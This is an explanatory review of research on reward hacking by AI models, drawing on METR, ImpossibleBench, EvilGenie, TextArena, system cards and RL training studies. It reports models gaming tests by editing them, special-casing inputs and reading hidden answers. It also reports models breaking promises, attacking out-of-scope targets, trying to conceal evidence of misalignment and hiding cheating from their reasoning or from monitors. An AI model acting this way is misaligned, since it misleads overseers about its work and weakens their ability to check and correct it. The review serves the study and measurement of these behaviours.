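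None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting hacks as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks without hacking, and counting them as successes treats an exploit as equivalent to doing the task. Dropping the runs makes the model look too capable if models hack mainly when they get stuck, because it removes runs that would have failed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is about 160 times the estimate. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 an upper end 2.3 times its estimate on the same suite.

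METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had the record for cheating, but its wide interval makes it hard to say whether it was more capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

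METR's standard method lowers a model's time horizon whenever the model hacks a task that it could have completed legitimately. Models that hack often would therefore look less capable than they are, and a plot of hacking against capability could hide a real link between the two.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

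### Can the o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol results show a trend?

The two evaluations differ too much to establish a trend. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a newer suite than the one it used for o3. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Longer tasks alone could raise the exploit rate per run. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

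How closely evaluators check runs can also vary. METR's staff read every o3 run in three groups of RE-Bench tasks because high scores had already exposed hacks there. Evaluators are likely to check a model more closely if it hacks openly, which would raise its measured rate further. METR claims that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models on the same harness. That comparison avoids some of these problems, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison with the 2025 figures.

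The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find the same ordering when it gave five models cybersecurity tasks and counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. The highest and lowest rates differ by about 13 runs, which could easily be chance. AISI found no link between cheating and capability across the five models, and thinks the differences come from how developers train them. Cybersecurity tasks reward breaking into things, so the result may not apply well to ordinary software work, but it makes it harder to attribute METR's finding to capability alone.

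More recent results also count against a simple upward trend. The AI security company Gray Swan published a reward hacking benchmark in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were among the models with rates of at least 10%.

### Why METR found open cheating partly reassuring

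METR thought it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because if OpenAI and outside testers could catch this, they would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited three of OpenAI's practices: it had not trained the model against its written reasoning, which might have taught the model to hide its intentions; it monitored the model's use inside the company; and it told METR about the incidents it found.

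METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR already had some grounds for concern, since OpenAI's incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. METR says that testing before release cannot settle whether training has made a model more honest or only better at evading monitors, and that settling this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

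Catching clumsy hacks is only limited evidence that monitors would catch careful ones, since a more careful model might leave much less evidence of cheating. AISI raises the same concern about more capable models, although it reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no undetected cheating in its published results.

Some evidence suggests that models' own statements are becoming less useful for detecting reward hacking. The Next Web reports that the models in AISI's tests often left their cheating out of their written reasoning and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. OpenAI cautioned that the model might recognise tests without saying so. On MALT, however, access to the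 reasoning made little difference to how well monitors caught reward hacking, probably because the hack also has to appear in the code.

A low rate could also mean that the model recognised the test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), writing in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This is a bigger problem for benchmarks built to catch hacking than for METR's capability tests, where the exploits are mostly accidental.

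## Tests of many models on the same tasks

The results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to compare because METR changed its tasks between the two evaluations. A fixed benchmark avoids that problem by giving every model the same opportunity to hack. Apart from chance and detection errors, any difference in exploit rate then comes from how skilled the models are at exploiting the tasks or how inclined they are to do it.

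These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of capability. Commercial models also differ in how hard their developers worked to discourage hacking, and a fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve, so better models have less need to hack.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) dealt with the second problem by making honest success impossible. It took 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes in real software projects from SWE-bench, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task. The "one-off" version makes one expected answer wrong, while the "conflicting" version keeps the right answer and adds a wrong one. For `to_minutes`, a one-off test might expect "1h30m" to give 91, and a conflicting pair would expect both 90 and 91.

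The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, so any pass is a hack and nobody has to judge the transcripts. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also discarded altered tests that the original, correct fix could still pass.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 hacked 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, the gaps were much smaller. GPT-5 hacked 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and chance could explain the differences.

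Zhong and colleagues measured capability by how many of the unaltered tasks each of their eight models solved. More capable models generally hacked more. The Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 are newer and more capable than Sonnet 3.7 but hacked less. OpenAI's models showed less improvement of this kind.

The benchmark counts only hacks that work, which weakens the general trend as evidence about propensity. A weak model that tries to special-case the tests and fails scores the same as a model that never tried. Some of the rise with capability could therefore come from greater skill at exploiting the tests. Models also hacked more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, which fits this explanation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut in a difficult task requires some understanding of the code.

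The wording of the prompt also strongly affected hacking rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both hacked more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, GPT-5 hacked 1% of the time and o3 33%. How the more capable GPT-5 compared with o3 therefore depended on the prompt. The prompt made less difference on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

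It's also debatable whether all these passes are bad behaviour. In many, the model corrects a test that really is wrong, which a user might want despite having forbidden it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, over 79% of the successful hacks by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, redefined equality, and wrote functions that gave different answers on successive calls. Excluding test edits would therefore lower the Claude rates far more than the OpenAI ones.

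### Repeated attempts and a way to stop

By default, agents in ImpossibleBench can submit up to ten times and see which tests failed after each attempt. Allowing multiple submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average hacking rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to hack after honest attempts fail. But extra submissions could also raise the hacking rate by letting a model repair a hack that didn't work the first time, and we can't tell from the number of passes which explanation is right.

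Zhong and colleagues got a larger effect by adding an option to flag the task for human intervention, which ended the run at once. In the standard setup, an agent that stopped to explain the flawed test would only receive another message about failed tests, because the harness required a fixed number of turns. With the option, GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. The option made much less difference for Opus 4.1.

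Flagging a task earns no points, so a model trying only to maximize its score would not have used the option. GPT-5 and o3 usually did use it, which suggests that much of their hacking happened because they had no acceptable way to give up. Part of the drop in hacking may instead be because runs that end early have fewer steps in which to hack.

### EvilGenie

Most real tasks have an honest solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested what agents do when they could succeed honestly but hacking is easy. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in May 2026.

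EvilGenie has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, of which 145 are unambiguous. In the other nine, either the verifier accepts only one of several valid answers or a test contradicts the problem statement. The agent has ten minutes and works in a folder that contains the problem, the visible tests and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit.

Gabor and colleagues used three automated detectors. They held out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent; checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files; and had language models judge the final code. In the most thorough part of the study, a person reviewed every case that any detector flagged.

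That part covered three commercial coding agents:

| Agent | Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 2 |

These counts exclude what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code submitted such solutions on 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. Counting them as reward hacking would raise its rate from about 2% to about 23% and leave Gemini CLI's unchanged.

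The held-out tests did not reliably separate heuristic solutions from honest ones. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all of them, and some honest programs failed one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. GPT-5, acting as a judge, raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and had no known misses, but it would probably do worse on larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, judge models caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

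To look for trends, Gabor and colleagues ran ten models in the same harness and used GPT-5 as the judge, without the held-out tests. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They measured capability by the share of problems each model solved.

The study found no significant trend in hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose, on both ambiguous and unambiguous problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a clear outlier on the unambiguous problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did on the ambiguous ones.

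Gabor and colleagues warn that the fall might not mean newer models are less prone to hacking. Models hack less on problems they can solve, so newer ones may still hack on harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Suppose, for example, that a model never hacks on problems it can solve and hacks on 5% of those it can't. If it solves 40% of a benchmark, it hacks on 3% of the problems. A successor that solves 90% and still hacks on 5% of the rest will hack on only 0.5% of the benchmark. If users then give the successor harder work, of which it can solve 40%, its rate goes back to 3%.

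EvilGenie's samples are also too small to detect modest changes. A model with no hacks in 145 problems could still have a true rate of 2%. Hacking rates are much higher on the nine ambiguous problems, but four hacks out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Gabor and colleagues think agents might hack more if the time limit were long enough for them to realise they were stuck, although extra time might also let them replace a hack with a proper solution.

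### Hack-Verifiable TextArena

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that software could detect when an agent used them. An agent playing a game such as Wordle or Tower of Hanoi can also browse a simulated file system. In single-player games, the file system might contain a hidden file with the answer, or source code that reveals a bug in the game. In two-player games, the agent may be able to read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

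This method also catches hacks that don't lead to a win, which ImpossibleBench would miss. But it flags any agent that reads the hidden answer file, even one that was just looking around.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and the hack rate is the share of runs with at least one hack. Averaged over the four exploits, the hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers measured honest capability separately, as a model's win rate in the games where it didn't hack.

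Honest win rate and hacking rate are not clearly related. Models that won more often by honest means hacked somewhat more in the single-player games with a hidden answer file (correlation about 0.39) and somewhat less in those with a bug (about −0.35). With only 12 models, chance could easily produce either correlation. The honest win rate is also imperfect because it excludes games in which the model hacked, which inflates the rate of a model that hacks mainly in games it would have lost.

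A model's rate on one exploit was a poor predictor of its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% of runs but read its opponent's instructions in 34%. A benchmark with only one of these exploits would have ranked the two models very differently depending on which exploit it included.

In the more informative experiment, Roth and colleagues made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly, while keeping the same two exploits available. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty across most of the models and games. They ran five models only ten times each per condition, so individual rates are rough, but the overall pattern supports the warning from Gabor and colleagues.

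Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. Models often took several games to find the answer file, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. This has a simpler explanation than "addictive", the word Roth and colleagues use for it. Finding the file takes exploration, but afterwards the model knows exactly where the answers are. Its exploit skill has gone up, so its hacking rate can rise without any change in propensity.

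### What the developers report

AI developers publish some of their own reward hacking results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 figures for a set of coding tasks prone to hacking. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 5% according to held-out tests and 14% according to a classifier. Both methods gave 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has not released the tasks and has given few details of how the classifier works.

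According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction not to hack, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses a different measure. Anthropic had a model search RL training episodes for cases where the trained model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials and earned reward for it. On a large group of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models back to Opus 4.6.

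After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test.

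| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone coding tasks, classifier | Claude Sonnet 4: 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 1% |
| Impossible coding problems, no added instruction | Claude Opus 4.6: 45% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Rewarded cheating in coding episodes during training | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5: 0.12% to 0.44% | Claude Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |
| Planted flag in ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

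The rate falls in every row, but the rows can't be read together as one trend. The last two Anthropic rows differ by a factor of hundreds because one counts hacks on tasks that can't be done honestly and the other counts rewarded hacks across ordinary training. Developers also choose which tests to publish. OpenAI's comparison starts from a model that METR had singled out for its high rate of cheating, so the drop to GPT-6 Astra may exaggerate the longer-term trend.

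The 0.06% figure could also reflect better verifiers, because rewarded cheating falls when verifiers block more attempts, even if the model tries just as often. Attempts were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

The newest models still hacked fairly often in other settings. Anthropic measured a reward hacking rate of about 15% for Mythos 5.1 on unfamiliar tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went after targets outside the challenge, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions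 ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so it's unclear whether it would do the same in a real one.

That uncertainty affects the good results too. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and monitors flagged reward hacking less often with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still showed less serious misbehaviour overall when runs with such awareness in either model's reasoning were left out. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models may have been aware of a possible evaluation without stating it.

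### Why the trends disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because only some of the tasks can be solved honestly. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be, so skill at honest work gives a stronger model no reason to avoid an exploit, and greater capability can still help it carry one out. It isn't surprising, then, that stronger models generally hacked more in ImpossibleBench, while Anthropic's stronger models hacked less in EvilGenie.

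This also explains why difficulty had opposite effects in ImpossibleBench and TextArena. Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi makes an honest win less likely but doesn't make the answer file harder to read. In ImpossibleBench, a harder original task leaves the chance of honest success at zero and makes the hack more work.

The studies also measure capability differently. Zhong and colleagues used success on the unaltered tasks, which keeps capability separate from hacking. Gabor and colleagues measured capability and hacking on the same problems, so a model that solves more of them has fewer left on which to hack, and some drop in its hacking rate is almost inevitable. Release date is an even worse measure of capability, because a new model may be small and cheap.

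The largest difficulty in comparing models is that developers train against hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the second-highest rate of the five models above on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, and was the outlier on EvilGenie's solvable problems. Anthropic has acknowledged that the model's training rewarded special-casing. Later Claude models were more capable but hacked less on both benchmarks, which would be odd if capability were the main cause of hacking. A change in training is a more natural explanation. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-6 Astra's training penalised cheating on other tasks but included nothing designed to imitate the planted-flag test.

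Other tests also found differences between developers. Rates in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found far more hacking among newer models in general, but no such increase among the GPT models it tested. The slope of a trend line through several companies' models therefore depends partly on which companies have the strongest models at the time.

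Anthropic's training process provides the clearest sign that capability still matters. Anthropic had checked its computer-use tasks for exploits by running older models on them, but those models could not find some of the hacks that Mythos 5.1 later used. An audit then found that around half of the tasks either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed these tasks from future training runs until it could improve them, and added training tasks meant to discourage hacking. If these changes work, the next model could be better at finding exploits and still have a lower exploit rate.

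## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing a model before and after RL removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies' models. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying RL to an existing model, V3. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining data, so those can't explain the difference if R1 hacks more than V3 on the same tasks.

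A difference in reward hacking rates before and after RL can have several explanations. A single RL run can make a model better at honest work, better at finding exploits and more willing to use them. Developers also often mix in other kinds of training, so RL may not be the only difference between the two versions.

### Four pairs of models in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs of models in eight settings, three of which involve coding:

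| Setting | What counts as a hack |
|---|---|
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing a summary of an article when the file is empty |
| Easy LiveCodeBench problems (coding) | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard LiveCodeBench problems (coding) | The same |
| Customer service | Leaving out the rating link more often with belligerent customers |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
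| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Giving a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In three of the pairs, the earlier version is an ordinary chat model and the later one is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. RL turned DeepSeek V3 into R1, Qwen 2.5 32B into QwQ-32B, and Mistral Medium 3 into Magistral 1.2. In the fourth pair, both versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think are reasoning models, and the later one went through RL and some preference training.

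The later version hacked more in every pair. The average exploit rate rose by 32% for OLMo, 56% for DeepSeek and up to 170% for the others. The small increase for OLMo is hard to interpret because its developers had trained the earlier version on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and R1, so it may have learned some of their behavior before its own RL began.

The average rate across the models rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the developers had used many coding problems in RL, so the models may have learned similar hacks there. The models may also have generalised from reasoning that contained no hacks.

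These are relative increases, which can make the gap between coding and other work look larger than it is. For example, a 301% increase would take a coding rate that started at 5% to 20%, and a 43% increase would take a rate elsewhere that started at 30% to 43%. Those rises are similar, at 15 and 13 percentage points.

### More able or more inclined?

Some of the increase in the coding settings probably comes from better skill at carrying out exploits, which the earlier models often lacked in the data-entry task. A LiveCodeBench submission has to pass all the correct tests as well as the wrong one, which is much easier for a model that can solve the problem.

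The two multiple-choice settings are more informative about propensity. The prompt identifies the option that will score highly, so the model doesn't have to find the hack and needs little skill to carry it out. Only one of the eight settings showed no increase, so the hacking rate must have risen in at least one of these two. This is evidence that RL makes models more inclined to hack, although multiple-choice questions are very different from agentic work.

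Changing how long a model reasons is an even tighter comparison, because the model itself stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at low and high reasoning effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. All six models hacked more at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, but if effort made no difference, the chance of all six rates going up would be only 1 in 64.

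However, the effect was small and inconsistent. Every model hacked less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales setting, more reasoning reduced hacking by the two Claude models but increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning turned off, the Claude models hacked at least as often as they did at high effort. Extra reasoning may help a model find an exploit in one case and reconsider using it in another.

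A model's inclination to hack also depends on what else it can do. In the three settings that contain an impossible task, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could end the session or skip the task. This greatly reduced hacking by OpenAI's models and Grok 4, but the other models hacked as often as before or slightly more. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar split on ImpossibleBench, where the option to ask for human help changed hacking rates much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for GPT-5 and o3.

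Letting models bail out worked best in data entry, where Grok's exploit rate fell to 7% and every other model's to below 3%. This option and instructions not to special-case the tests both worked less well on the coding problems, but a similar instruction in the sales setting brought the exploit rate close to zero.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of the two lowest average hacking rates in these eight settings, although it stood out for hacking on EvilGenie's solvable problems. A model's rank can depend heavily on the tasks, which is another reason to compare a model with its own earlier version.

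### Did o3 learn to follow its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested inclination more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run that built o3's capabilities. The run included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers tested whether a checkpoint would change its behaviour to suit its verifier, which they call the grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what different authorities prefer. One copy of the checkpoint learned from these that the grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. A model that ignores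 the grader would not write more comprehensions because the grader favours them. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and a test about promises, but weaker and mixed on two others, one of which used more realistic agentic exercises.

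In the test about promises, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish the task. The documents in this case set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it was trained on any documents. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the other condition, in which it became mostly honest once it was taught that the grader rewarded honesty.

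Greater skill can't easily explain these results, because every checkpoint was able to write a loop or keep a promise. Later checkpoints might have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none that adequately explained the change. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

Following a grader's taste in code seems to be connected to reward hacking, though it is not itself reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in environments that rewarded editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models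 had apparently learned something broader than that one exploit.

### How hacking takes hold during training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tracked reward hacking during training in a very simple environment. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can change the target or make the test always pass. A separate check of the arithmetic shows which solutions are real.

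Only two of eight small models learned to reward hack under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common step before RL, training the models that hadn't hacked on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The models still almost never hacked at the start of RL, but many began to within 100 training steps. Hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B.

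Fewer than 200 bad examples changed how RL affected these models, but a test just before RL would have shown almost no sign of this. Someone comparing models before and after RL can therefore attribute to RL a tendency that began earlier. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples and found that hacking generally began sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%.

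The examples also seem to have affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. As hacking spread, some models stopped using correct solutions they had been finding before. Hacks learned in this environment carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems.

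The same problem appeared in larger models doing more realistic work. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on repairs to real software projects. These projects use Git, which records every change, so a project's history can include the fix the agent is supposed to write. The team removed the obvious links to later versions, but as training went on, the agent found other ways to get them, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy.

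The team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool such as `git` or `curl`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It kept network access on because agents also need it for legitimate work such as installing packages. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that these measures had effectively eliminated the hacking.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* plots benchmark performance during RL with and without the blocker, but doesn't give an exploit rate. Without the blocker, performance could rise because the model got better at programming or at searching for the answer. The team plausibly links the new exploits to growing capability, but RL also rewarded every exploit that worked, so the curves can't show whether the model became more able to find exploits or more inclined to use them.

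*Maco-RL* (2026) similarly describes agents that found fixes in Git history or copied the missing code from duplicates elsewhere in the environment. Its developers also closed the leaks, deleting the history and the copies and restoring any test files that the agents had changed.

### When RL produces little hacking

RL doesn't always have this effect, even when every problem contains an exploit. EleutherAI, an open research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment, while others are hard for the best open models. Each problem also contains a hint that makes it possible to work out the exploit.

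EleutherAI tried many forms of RL on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned reward hacking very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable verifier's scores and a secure verifier's grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because the exploitable verifier also passed some honest programs with bugs.

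EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. This came close to measuring skill and propensity separately:

| Model after training on examples | Exploits used when asked to look for them | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally good at finding exploits, so differences in skill can't explain why GPT-OSS 20B used them more often. Without being asked, it used about seven in ten of the exploits it could manage, and Qwen 3 32B used fewer than one in seven, assuming the middle column measures skill. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another, which would also explain why they learned slowly under RL.

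Qwen 3 models can learn to hack quickly in other environments, though. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports hack rates of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B after RL in an environment where models can rewrite the tests. The same trick works on every problem there, so a model doesn't need to generalise. EleutherAI's problems have 26 kinds of exploit, so a hack that works on one problem may not work on the next. A later model for EleutherAI's problems, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, was trained before any RL on about 70,000 documents about reward hacking and almost 3,000 about these exploits.

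The difficulty and order of the training problems also affect hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models hacked less when they trained on easier problems. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate nearly unchanged, so the easier problems didn't just delay hacking. Deng and colleagues found orderings of the same problems that let models train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The exploit rate after RL therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the model's initial capability.

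### Can training a model's character prevent hacking?

Developers also train models to follow written principles, often called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether this training protects a model when later RL rewards hacking. They taught GPT-OSS-20B a constitution of five rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, through synthetic documents, example answers and RL with a judge that rewarded following the rules.

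They then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions with multi-turn RL in coding environments that could all be hacked. The environments came from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B reliably learned to hack in these environments and then also hacked in quite different ones.

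During reinforcement learning, the original GPT-OSS-20B's hack rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks in ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. Its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell slightly, so the increase doesn't reflect a general gain in capability. The character-trained models also learned to hack on ImpossibleBench. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of each training step didn't reduce the hacking. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that agentic examples might work better.

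Character training did have some lasting effect. On short written tasks that state how to exploit the grading, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. They had learned to follow the rule in conversation, but they broke it when writing code in environments that rewarded doing so.

Monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. If so, measured exploit rates could understate hacking more for character-trained models than for the originals.

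This was a severe test, because every coding environment could be hacked. The results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, and character training was run only once for each constitution. The results show that character training can fail under strong pressure to hack, but a real training run with occasional loopholes might produce much less hacking.

### Episode length during training

None of these studies varied episode length during RL to measure its effect on hacking, and no published experiment seems to have done so. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists multi-turn RL as future work and suggests that hacking may become more pronounced when an agent can exploit the reward through a series of actions.

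*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) varied episode length by training agents on web tasks with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents with the five-step limit learned quickly, but later got worse and often stopped too early even when they had more time. The comparison covers performance, not hacking.

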